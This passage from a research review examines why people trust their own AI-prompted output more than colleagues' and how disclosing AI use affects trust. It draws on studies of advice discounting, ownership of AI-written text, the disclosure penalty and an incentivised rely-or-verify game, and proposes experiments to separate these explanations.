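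This evidence makes the harsh view of others' AI use look less unfair. Anyone who accepts an unchecked answer may later pass it on to someone else. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two designers with little data-science experience handed in complete analyses but then could answer none of the researchers' questions about how the analyses worked. A recipient who suspected that these designers had outsourced the work would have been right. Many people may be wrong to assume that their own use is different.

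### Relying on AI without trusting it

People can also rely on AI output while saying they distrust it. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of the University of Melbourne conducted with the consultancy KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. If the first two percentages describe the same people, at least 20% of them relied on unchecked output from systems they weren't willing to trust.

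That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because trust in AI systems in general covers medical diagnosis and hiring as well as office work. Someone might reject AI for those purposes but let it summarise a memo, so it helps to look at studies of particular tasks. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants often used a chatbot's answers to finish a task while doubting their accuracy. Some asked the same question again to see whether the answer changed. This would catch a made-up answer that changes when the question is repeated, but not a mistake that the chatbot makes every time.

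Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about where they went for help. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI a great deal despite distrusting it, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student knew that AI made mistakes but said, "I use it way more than I probably should". Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the study relied on the students' own accounts of their behaviour. Still, the interviews suggest that convenience and embarrassment can outweigh trust when people choose where to get help.

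Sometimes people use AI despite their discomfort because they have no better option. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues was the participant least comfortable delegating to AI, but still produced a notebook that was 63% complete and said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

High trust doesn't always change behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A stated preference for one's own AI output over a colleague's may likewise have little effect on behaviour.

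### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI output, varied only whether they or someone else had prompted it, and recorded whether they acted on it. Cardon and Coman varied who had sent an email but asked only for ratings. Maier and colleagues measured real decisions but compared a chatbot with a human adviser. *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration* (Nemeth and Czuprak, 2025) reports a randomised trial on whether people value a text more when they made it themselves with ChatGPT. That is closer, but people can value their own text highly without acting on it.

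Researchers could run the missing experiment by asking some participants to produce a market report with an AI model, then giving each report to a second participant as a colleague's work. Some reports would contain a planted error, and both participants would decide whether to act on the report, with money at stake. Suppose the people who prompted the reports accepted 90% of the sound ones and 70% of the flawed ones. If recipients accepted 70% and 50%, they would be more suspicious, but discernment, the difference between the two rates, would be 0.20 in both groups. If recipients instead accepted 80% and 40%, their discernment would be 0.40, and their suspicion would be helping them.

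The people who prompted the reports would also know things the recipients didn't, such as whether the model had searched for sources or changed its estimate when questioned. Giving some recipients the full conversation would show how much of any difference comes from this information and how much from having done the prompting.

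## Why would the same AI output seem more reliable to the person who prompted it?

There are at least four reasons why a person who prompts an AI model might trust the result more than a colleague who receives it does. The person who prompted knows more about how the result came about. People give other people's opinions less weight than their own. They value things they helped to make. They may also believe that they check AI output more carefully than others do. If the sender of the market report is confident because they know something, the recipient should find out what it is, but if the sender is confident because they worked hard on the report, the recipient can ignore their confidence.

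### What the sender knows

The sender knows things that the finished report doesn't show, such as what they asked for and which figures they checked. They can also ask the model about a figure that looks odd, while the recipient has to ask the sender, who may have forgotten.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which 22 professional analysts verified analyses that an AI tool had produced. They first asked what the tool had done, and considered whether the results made sense only after something looked off. Someone who receives only the finished report can't start by checking what the tool did.

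A sender who has carefully checked a report can reasonably trust it more than the recipient does. Suppose one in five AI-drafted reports has a serious flaw before checking, and a careful check fixes three quarters of those flaws. After the check, the sender should put the chance of a serious flaw at 5%, while a recipient who knows only that about half of senders check should put it at 12.5%.

But a sender who skipped the check should be less confident than the recipient, because they know the chance is still 20%. Information can therefore explain why careful senders trust their reports more than recipients do, but not why careless ones would. Most ChatGPT users in the Aalto study rarely prompted more than once per question, and someone who works that way learns little that a reader of the answer wouldn't know.

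The person who prompted the AI may also know less about where a claim came from than the recipient might assume. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) had 15 researchers think aloud while exploring scientific literature with AI tools. The researchers had trouble establishing where the output came from, and its confident tone made it harder to see which parts needed the most scrutiny. A sender who couldn't trace the market size to a source can't point the recipient to one.

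### How people weigh other people's opinions

Psychologists measure how much people listen to others with judge–adviser experiments. A participant, the judge, estimates something, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the judge moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

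Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, including the opening of the Suez Canal, and paid them a bonus for accuracy. The weight a student gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. A student who first says 1905, sees that an adviser said 1830 and settles on 1885 gives the advice a weight of (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight would have been 0.48.

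The average weight given to advice in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it less than half the weight on average. They had no good reason to favour their own estimates, which were off by 56 years on average, compared with about 50 for the advisers, who were also students. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best average weight would have been 0.44.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency egocentric discounting. They attribute it to decision-makers knowing their own reasons for an opinion but not their adviser's. A judge who guesses 1905 may be thinking of an old photograph of steamships in the canal, but is given no reasons for the adviser's guess of 1830.

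Yaniv's later results fit this explanation. Judges whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the others 0.33, as one would expect if people who know more can think of more reasons for their own view. In another experiment, knowledgeable judges gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own estimate, but only 0.17 when it was distant. Yaniv doubts that vanity explains the pattern, because it wouldn't readily account for why the weight people give advice depends on how much they know. The students who served as judges also didn't have to save face, since they typed their answers privately.

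People seem to favour their own opinion over someone else's only if they formed it first. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the calories in foods. Some saw other people's estimates before they could form their own, and they weighed those estimates without bias and were more accurate than participants who could guess first. A recipient who has never thought about the new country might likewise accept the report's market size, while one who expected a much smaller market might move only a quarter of the way towards it. Hearing from more people may not help much, since according to Yaniv (2012), people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two of them or eight.

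Egocentric discounting explains the recipient's doubts better than the sender's confidence, because the model's answer is advice to the sender too. A sender who had already guessed the market size should discount the model's estimate just as the recipient would. Discounting leads the recipient to trust the estimate less than the sender does if the sender had no initial view, which may be why they asked, or has come to regard the model's answer as their own.

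Discounting advice in Yaniv's experiment was an error, but it made the judges only slightly less accurate. The little weight they gave the advice still cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to that weight on every question would have reduced the remaining error by only another 3% to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting may be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting people too much can have very bad consequences. Advice from a colleague who wants the launch to go ahead may deserve less weight than advice from a randomly chosen student. But a recipient who knows little about the market can lose more by discounting a sound report than Yaniv's students did by discounting advice. As *Context of advice* points out, giving an expert's advice only the same weight as one's own opinion is too little.

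Unlike an adviser's date, a market report comes with pages of reasons. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge reasons differently when they think somebody else wrote them. In the first experiment, 237 participants solved five logic puzzles and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the puzzles again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answers. On one puzzle, the researchers misreported each participant's earlier answer and presented the real answer and argument as someone else's.

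About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, and in a second experiment 58% did. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. In the first experiment, they turned down 66% of their invalid arguments and 41% of their valid ones, a discernment of 0.25. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

So these participants benefited from being suspicious of "someone else", and their mistake was going easy on their own arguments earlier. However, the trick also made them believe that their own answer was different from the one the argument supported. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters, because people examine an argument less carefully when they already accept its conclusion. A recipient who wants the launch might therefore read the report as uncritically as the sender did.

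### Ownership and control

People value things more when they have built them. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely called this the IKEA effect in 2012. According to Info Nexus' *The IKEA Effect*, participants who assembled a plain IKEA storage box offered an average of $0.78 for it, while others offered $0.48 for an identical preassembled box. People who folded origami cranes and frogs valued them at nearly five times what others would pay. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) cites earlier research in which people also expected others to share their high opinion of what they had made. A sender who feels this way about the market report may be puzzled that anyone wants to check it.

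The effect also appeared in an experiment on creating images with AI. In *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024) found that the 174 participants in Germany valued the images more when they put more effort into them.

But people can value something without believing it. A storage box makes no claims to believe, and someone could be proud of a report while doubting its forecast. Ownership could still make the sender less willing to look for errors.

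People don't necessarily feel that AI-generated text is theirs, though. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and post them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, changed up to 30 words of one written by the AI model GPT-3, picked one of three AI postcards, and accepted one AI postcard unchanged. They then marked on a scale whether each text belonged to them or to the AI.

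All three ways of using AI lowered participants' sense of ownership compared with writing by hand, with no significant difference between the three. Yet for each AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most of the others signed with their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect, and they found it again in a second study with 96 people. One participant saw the AI as only a way for writers to express what they already meant. So the sender's name on the market report doesn't show that the sender feels it is theirs.

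What people contribute to a text seems to affect whether they feel it is theirs. Draxler and colleagues found that participants who felt more in control of a postcard also felt more ownership of it. Joshi and Vogel found in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) that people felt more ownership of AI-written short stories when they wrote longer prompts. In the experiments in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), the sense of ownership was only weakly related to the number of words in the prompt and more closely related to people's mental effort, so effort may matter more than length.

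More effort doesn't always give people a stronger sense of ownership. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment with AI-generated apps meant to help people change their behaviour. People felt the most ownership when the AI had personalised the app using their profile and they had done nothing else. Helping to design the app was more demanding and lowered their sense of ownership.

A sense of ownership may not explain why senders trust their AI output, because people can apparently rely on AI text more while feeling less ownership of it. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compared people who wrote with an ordinary AI assistant to people whose assistant used the passages they had highlighted while reading. The group with the personalised assistant accepted more of its output (49% against 31%) but rated their ownership of the text lower (3.7 against 4.8).

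*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals that an AI model had written for them, and that this accounted for about a third of the effect of AI authorship on whether they later acted on the goals. But this finding may not apply to judging whether a market size is correct, because that depends on evidence rather than motivation.

If ownership causes the gap, it should be largest when the sender has put a lot of thought into the report, even if none of that thought went into checking it. The sender's extra confidence would then be a mistake. Spending an afternoon on the wording of a prompt doesn't make the sales forecast more accurate, though comparing the forecast with last year's sales might.

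### Overrating one's own care

The sender may also believe that they check AI output and that other people don't. Celiktutan and colleagues' participants thought they used ChatGPT for inspiration while others outsourced their work to it, and many of the people Chung and colleagues surveyed believed they used it more critically than others. As with the estimates of who did the work, the two beliefs can't both be true of everyone, but people might be right about their own checking and too pessimistic about everyone else's.

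Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants predicted that they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while people who did the tasks used it for 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. On five of the tasks, only about 2% of people predicted using AI, but between 21% and 54% used it. If people don't realise how often they will turn to AI, they may not realise how often they accept its answers either.

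They also misjudge how good the result is. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that participants in the Aalto study scored three points higher with AI than a comparison population did without it, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 people found the same. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately, so the office's AI expert may be especially likely to overrate their own reports. The Next Web reports that in the experiment with the usually wrong AI model, participants' confidence rose from 30% to 76% when they had its advice, even though they gave fewer right answers.

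Survey answers are harder to interpret. In the survey of 47 countries, 47% of employees said they had used AI in ways that others could consider inappropriate, and 63% said they had seen other employees do so, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. These figures could both be accurate, since several people can see the same employee misuse AI, so the gap may not mean that people judge others more harshly than themselves. The two thirds who admitted to using unevaluated output know they don't always check, though they might still think they check when it matters.

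Senders may trust an AI-generated report more than its recipient does because they overrate their own care in checking it, or because they have information the recipient lacks. Comparing senders' confidence with what they checked would help to distinguish these explanations. Senders who barely checked the report would still trust it more than the recipient does if they were overrating their care, but would trust it less if the gap came from information. If senders are overrating their care, the error is theirs, and the recipient's doubts would be reasonable even if the recipient couldn't say what was wrong with the report.

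### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

The explanations also predict different results if the sender attaches the full conversation log. If the gap comes from a difference in information, the log should close it, because the recipient would know most of what the sender knows. If it comes from ownership, the log should make little difference, since reading about someone else's effort doesn't make the report feel like your own. If it comes from inflated self-assessment, the log won't correct the sender's opinion of themselves, and a log that shows a single prompt and no checking could make the recipient trust the report even less.

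People discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it. A log might supply some of those reasons and so reduce this egocentric discounting somewhat. But participants in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues could read the arguments in full and still rejected more than half of them.

Researchers could test this with the missing experiment, in which people decide whether to act on sound and flawed reports that they or someone else prompted. They would also need to randomly assign whether participants can consult the log. The researchers could have the AI model insert an error as it writes each flawed report, so that the person who prompted it wouldn't know about the error.

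Suppose that the people who prompted the reports accept 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones, while recipients without the log accept 70% and 50%. The most informative group would be the recipients who get the log:

| Recipients with the log accept | Discernment | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of sound and 60% of flawed reports | 0.30 | Information explains the gap |
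| 70% of sound and 50% of flawed reports | 0.20 | Ownership, self-assessment or discounting explains it |
| 90% of sound and 80% of flawed reports | 0.10 | The log makes recipients more trusting but worse at spotting flaws |
| 85% of sound and 25% of flawed reports | 0.60 | The log shows flaws that the people who prompted the reports missed |

The third result is a real possibility. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, experiments with AI decision aids have found that explanations can make people rely on the AI more whether or not it is right. In an experiment without flawed reports, this extra reliance would look like the gap closing.

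The second result would leave three possible explanations, so the researchers would need a few additions to the study. To test for discounting, they could have some recipients estimate the market size before reading the report. To test for ownership, they could give some participants a finished prompt and have others write their own. To see who overrates their own care, they could ask people how many figures they checked and compare the answers with the log. People who prompted a report would remember what they did even if they couldn't see the log, so the researchers could show them the report again weeks later as if it were a colleague's, much as Trouche and colleagues did with arguments.

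Lima and colleagues have come closest to this experiment, with images instead of reports. They held an online art competition with 432 participants, in which 95 people made an image with the AI model DALL-E 3 and scored it from 0 to 10. Other participants, some of whom had made their own image for the competition, scored the same images. These raters could see every prompt and discarded image, and how long the creator had taken.

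Even so, creators scored their images 1.7 points higher than the judges who had also made one, and 2.0 points higher than the judges who hadn't. Participants put in little work, spending about six minutes on an image on average. The gap is hard to attribute to information, because the judges had nearly all the information the creators had. Ownership seems a better explanation, though not in the sense of authorship. Judges who had made their own images were more inclined to call the creators authors than the creators were to call themselves authors. Like the people who signed GPT-3's postcards, the creators seem to have doubted that the work was theirs.

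Judges who had made an image with the tool gave creators more credit for creativity and skill than other judges did, but they didn't score the images significantly higher. If this holds in offices, recipients who use AI themselves may give the sender more credit for a report without thinking better of the report.

The competition differed from the proposed experiment in several ways. Every judge had the log, so nobody knows whether the gap would have been wider if the judges had seen only the images. The ten best images won $25 each, which gave creators a reason to score their own highly whatever they thought of them. The scores also reflected taste, so a creator and a judge could disagree without either being wrong, whereas an estimate of market size can be inaccurate.

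## How much trust does a sender lose when the recipient learns that AI was used?

Every judge in the art competition knew that DALL-E 3 had made the images, but the recipient of the market report may not know that AI was involved until the sender or someone else tells them. The report's text doesn't change when they find out, so any loss of confidence comes from a new opinion of its source. Psychologists have studied for decades how a source's perceived expertise and honesty affect whether people believe its message, an effect they call source credibility.

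In a classic Yale experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss asked students for their opinions on four topics, including whether an atomic submarine was practical and whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. The students later read an article on each topic, attributed to a trusted source for some and a distrusted one for the rest. The submarine article, for example, came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. When students trusted the source, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article's position, compared with about 7% when they didn't.

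Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, so their distrust affected only what they accepted. Four weeks later, the difference in opinion had disappeared. Those who had read a trusted source had moved back towards their earlier opinions, and those who had read a distrusted one had moved towards its position, apparently because they no longer connected the argument with its source. Similarly, someone who discounts the market report because AI drafted it might remember the market size a month later but forget having doubted it.

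A recipient's trust depends on the sender's expertise and honesty, and learning that AI was used could make them doubt either. They may think that the sender couldn't have done the analysis alone, or that the sender passed off a machine's work as their own. The sender can answer a doubt about expertise by explaining how the analysis works. A doubt about honesty is harder to answer, because the recipient will also discount the sender's reply.

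### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how disclosing AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. These percentages are falls in average trust, not the share of people who stopped trusting the sender.

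Students trusted a professor who used AI for grading less than one who used a teaching assistant, so their objection wasn't only to delegating the grading (Glessmer, 2025, *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on “The transparency dilemma”*). Glessmer also notes that people trusted someone who used AI for a task even less than an AI system that did the task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to the user's ambiguous role, because if nobody knows which parts the professor graded, it is unclear what the professor is responsible for.

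Ober reports that trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. According to the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments, the result was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory (OBHDP, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, 2025). Participants who knew AI well and used it often also had less trust in people who used it. A positive view of technology reduced the effect slightly, the researchers write in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025).

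Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's behaviour is proper in its setting. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, splits legitimacy into three judgments: whether people normally do the job this way (typicality), whether the person puts care and effort into it (commitment), and whether the result sincerely reflects the person's own judgment (authenticity).

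The researchers asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns and explained them in writing. One thought the acquaintance was "taking the easy route", and another found the practice insincere. The explanations fitted the three judgments, but the researchers' own descriptions had prompted them. For instance, participants were told that one kind of legitimacy concerns whether actions are right and sincere, so it isn't surprising that the answers mentioned sincerity. The other 54 people, over 40% of the sample, had no concerns.

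In another experiment in the follow-up, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice dismissing a coworker. Some saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If one picked a participant at random from each group, the one who hadn't been told about ChatGPT would trust the director more in about 63% of cases.

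Disclosure made the director seem less typical, and participants who found the director less typical also saw less commitment and authenticity and reported less trust. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the judgments formed in that order, because they measured them without varying them separately. If typicality does come first, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because it would no longer seem unusual enough to make recipients question the sender's effort.

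Readers also expect personal attention in a dismissal notice. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) argues more generally that the research covers a few narrow kinds of writing, although people expect very different things from an apology letter and a technical manual. The market report is closer to the manual. Its recipient has less reason to care whether the sender was sincere, but good reason to care whether anyone checked the competitor table.

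### Disclosing AI use or being found out

Senders lose some trust when they disclose that they used AI, but in the 13 experiments they lost the most when a third party exposed it, for example with a detector. Schilke told Ober that such exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

A sender who cares only about their reputation may still do better to stay silent, because most people who keep quiet may never be found out. If being found out loses a sender twice as much trust as disclosing, silence is better for their reputation whenever the chance of being found out is below one half. That chance may be low between colleagues, since people tend to assume that those close to them rarely use chatbots to write.

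In an experiment with 1,500 people, Long (2025, *The disclosure dilemma*) found a similar trade-off for public health messages. People who were told at the start that AI had generated a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. If nobody told them, they didn't suspect AI in messages of professional quality. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, found no loss of learning, as their students remembered as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted. A reader who is told in advance that AI wrote the market report might skim it, and so miss both its errors and its useful findings.

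People seem to want AI use disclosed, but they trust a text less when it is. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a work email or social media post in favour of remote work, supposedly sent by someone called JT. After reading it, participants learned that JT had written it alone, with help from an AI tool, or not at all. They thought it important to disclose AI use, yet they found the text less trustworthy and authentic when AI was involved, and were less willing to use what it said. The disclosure therefore changed their opinion of a text they had already read. However, the study measured stated willingness to rely on the text, and nobody had to act on it.

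### Competence and effort

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif became interested in the subject after employees told her that they hesitated to use AI because of how colleagues would react rather than the quality of its output.

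*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier summary of the research, reports that participants judged employees who got help from AI to be less competent, less diligent and lazier than employees who got other help or none. The other help could come from a colleague or different software, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* So participants weren't penalising employees merely for needing help.

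Laziness doesn't fit neatly under either expertise or honesty. A skilled, honest analyst may still send a market report with unchecked figures because checking them would take all afternoon. When recipients judge a sender's effort, they are roughly guessing whether the sender checked the work. That guess is more relevant to the report's quality than whether the sender seems authentic.

Reif and colleagues also included a hiring task in which participants' choices affected what they earned. Participants who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, by contrast, even frequent AI users trusted other users less. One possible reason for the difference is that people lose money if they turn down a good candidate in an incentivised task, but not if they give a low rating. People who know from experience that AI can improve the work might say they trust its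 users less and hire them anyway.

Some evidence suggests that professionals also rate a person as less competent for using AI, even when the work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers assessed the same code, supposedly written by another engineer with or without AI. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger when the author was a woman or an older worker. Because the code was the same, its quality can't justify the larger penalty for these groups.

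Patients react similarly to doctors who say they use AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less competent and less warm than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The effects were stronger among younger participants, which suggests the penalty won't disappear as an older generation retires.

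The sender may lose coworkers' help as well as their good opinion. According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, coworkers are less inclined to help someone they see as dependent on AI. This could also make the sender's work worse, if one of those coworkers would have caught an error in it.

### The rely-or-verify game

Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues went further than most by making managers put money on their trust. They published six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, and Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, describes the "rely-or-verify" game that they used:

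1. A worker wrote a social media post promoting a university research platform, by whatever method they liked, and reported how many minutes it had taken.
2. The researchers ran the post through Originality.ai, a commercial detection tool, to identify whether the worker had written it, generated it with a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT, or copied it from someone else.
3. A manager learned how the software had classified the post, but never saw the post.
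4. The manager chose either to rely on the worker's reported time or to pay for a check.

If the manager relied on an honest report, the manager earned $1.50 and the worker earned $0.75. If the manager relied on an exaggerated report, the manager earned nothing and the worker earned up to $1.50. A manager who paid a fee to check the report was left with $1.00.

These payments determine how much trust the manager needs. If h is the probability that the worker reported honestly, relying earns an average of

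1.50 × h + 0 × (1 − h) = 1.50h

Checking earns $1.00, so relying earns more on average only if h is greater than 1.00 / 1.50, or two thirds. A manager who thinks that 60% of such workers are honest should therefore check, even though she believes most of them told the truth. A manager who dislikes risk would want h to be somewhat higher than two thirds before relying.

In the first study, 392 full-time managers with an average of 10.5 years of supervisory experience played the game. They relied on 68% of workers who had written the post themselves, 24% of those who had used an LLM, and 11% of those who had plagiarised. Survey measures of trust were also lower for LLM users than for workers who had written their own posts.

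These numbers are the shares of managers who chose to rely, not the managers' estimates of how honest each group was. Near the threshold, a modest difference in belief can produce a large difference in behaviour. If managers' estimates of honesty had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, average estimates of 71% for workers who wrote their own posts and 60% for AI users would produce roughly the reliance rates that the researchers found. A slightly lower estimate of AI users' honesty may have been enough to make most managers pay for a check.

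The game mostly tests the honesty component of credibility. Managers decided whether a statement about working time was true, and the drop remained after controlling for ratings of the worker's competence and professionalism. For the recipient of the market report, the closest equivalent is the sender's note saying "I checked the numbers". If the recipient believes that note less because AI drafted the report, they lose one of the few pieces of information they have about how it was made.

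Two features of the game may have made the drop in trust larger. The managers learned about the AI from detection software, which is closer to exposure than to disclosure, and in the 13 experiments exposure reduced trust more than disclosure did. The software also checked for plagiarism, so managers may have taken "generated by an LLM" as an accusation. A colleague who mentions in passing that ChatGPT helped with a draft might lose less trust.

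#### Were the managers wrong to distrust AI users?

AI users had more opportunity to exaggerate how long they worked. Someone who spends 20 minutes writing a post has little reason to lie about it, but someone who generates it in two minutes may be embarrassed to say so or see a chance to claim 20. A manager who reasoned this way was guessing how long the work took, which is little evidence of whether the post was any good.

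Whether the managers were right depends on how many AI users exaggerated. The table shows what managers would earn on average at three rates of honesty, given that they relied on AI users 24% of the time.

| AI users who reported honestly | Average pay for always relying | Pay for always checking | Average pay at the managers' 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.20 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 67% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
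| 50% | $0.75 | $1.00 | $0.94 |

If 80% of AI users were honest, the managers distrusted them too much and gave up an average of $0.15 each time. This would be disuse of a person's word instead of a machine's output. If only half were honest, the managers still relied on them too often. The reliance rates can't show which is true because they measure the managers' choices, not the workers' honesty.

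The drop from 68% to 24% is strong evidence that managers penalize AI use, but it doesn't show on its own that they are wrong to. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that Yochanan Bigman, one of the researchers, said an employee may produce better work with AI and "still lose their manager's trust simply because AI was involved". This matches what the managers did, since none of them saw the work. But a manager who knows nothing else about a worker should use any information that predicts honesty, and whether the worker used AI might predict it.

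Suppose the two groups had been the same size, and 80% of the workers who wrote their own posts and 50% of the AI users had reported honestly. At their actual rates of reliance on each group, managers would have relied on 51% of the honest reports and 37% of the exaggerated ones. Their discernment, the difference between those two rates, would have been about 0.15. If both groups had been equally honest, discernment would have been zero, and knowing about the AI would only have made managers reject honest workers more often.

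Even in the better case, the managers relied on 24% of AI users without any way of knowing which of them had told the truth. To do better, they would have needed information about each worker, such as a log of start and finish times.

#### A policy that encourages AI use

The penalty persisted when the managers used AI tools themselves and regardless of how important the task was. Of the conditions the researchers tested, only a company policy that explicitly encouraged AI use removed the statistically significant difference in trust between AI users and workers who did the task on their own.

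A company's permission to use AI wasn't enough to protect managers' trust in workers who used it, according to Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew article *שימוש בבינה מלאכותית בעבודה פוגע באמון המנהלים*. One reason might be that when a company merely allows AI, using it is still the worker's choice, and managers can draw conclusions from it. When the company asks everyone to use AI, a worker who does so is following instructions. This explanation also fits the account of legitimacy in the 13 experiments, whose researchers recommended that workplaces treat AI use as normal.

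The policy weakened the penalty until it was no longer statistically significant, but a smaller penalty may remain. The policy also changes only what managers think of AI users. If AI users did exaggerate their hours more often, and kept doing so under the policy, managers who stopped worrying about it would lose money.

Most of the evidence comes from short games between strangers. In the sixth study, conducted in the field, academic supervisors assessed their graduate students' real work and also trusted students less when the students used an LLM. The penalty is therefore less likely to be a product of the game, although Schilke and Reimann caution that their results may not extend to established relationships. A recipient who has worked with the sender for five years has much better evidence of the sender's honesty than whether they used ChatGPT.

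Tangermann reports that Meyers and colleagues worry the penalty could encourage "shadow AI", the undisclosed use of AI at work. Recipients would then learn less about how colleagues made their reports, and would tend to distrust senders who disclosed using AI while still trusting those who used it without saying so.

### When AI corrects the sender's mistakes

The study by Kim and colleagues suggests that a sender doesn't regain any trust by using AI as a safeguard. In the versions with a mistake, a student chose a course that broke the scheduling rules, and the adviser didn't notice at first. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, an AI assistant found it when the adviser asked it to check the schedule, or the assistant flagged it while monitoring automatically.

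Participants rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence separately, and all three ratings were lower when the adviser had made a mistake. A lower expertise rating makes sense, but overlooking a scheduling rule is hardly evidence of dishonesty or ill will. People may not distinguish the components of credibility as sharply as theorists do. If so, a recipient who finds one wrong price in the market report might also start to doubt the sender's honesty, and one who learns that the sender used AI might think less of both the sender's skill and honesty.

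The AI assistant gained no trust despite being right every time it stepped in. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a correction shows people both that the process can recover from errors and that the adviser needed correcting. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the second signal. A further analysis found the data about four to seven times more likely if it made no difference whether the adviser called on the assistant or the assistant monitored the meeting automatically. The researchers also think trust in the assistant may have barely moved partly because it never erred, which gave participants little occasion to compare it with a worse one.

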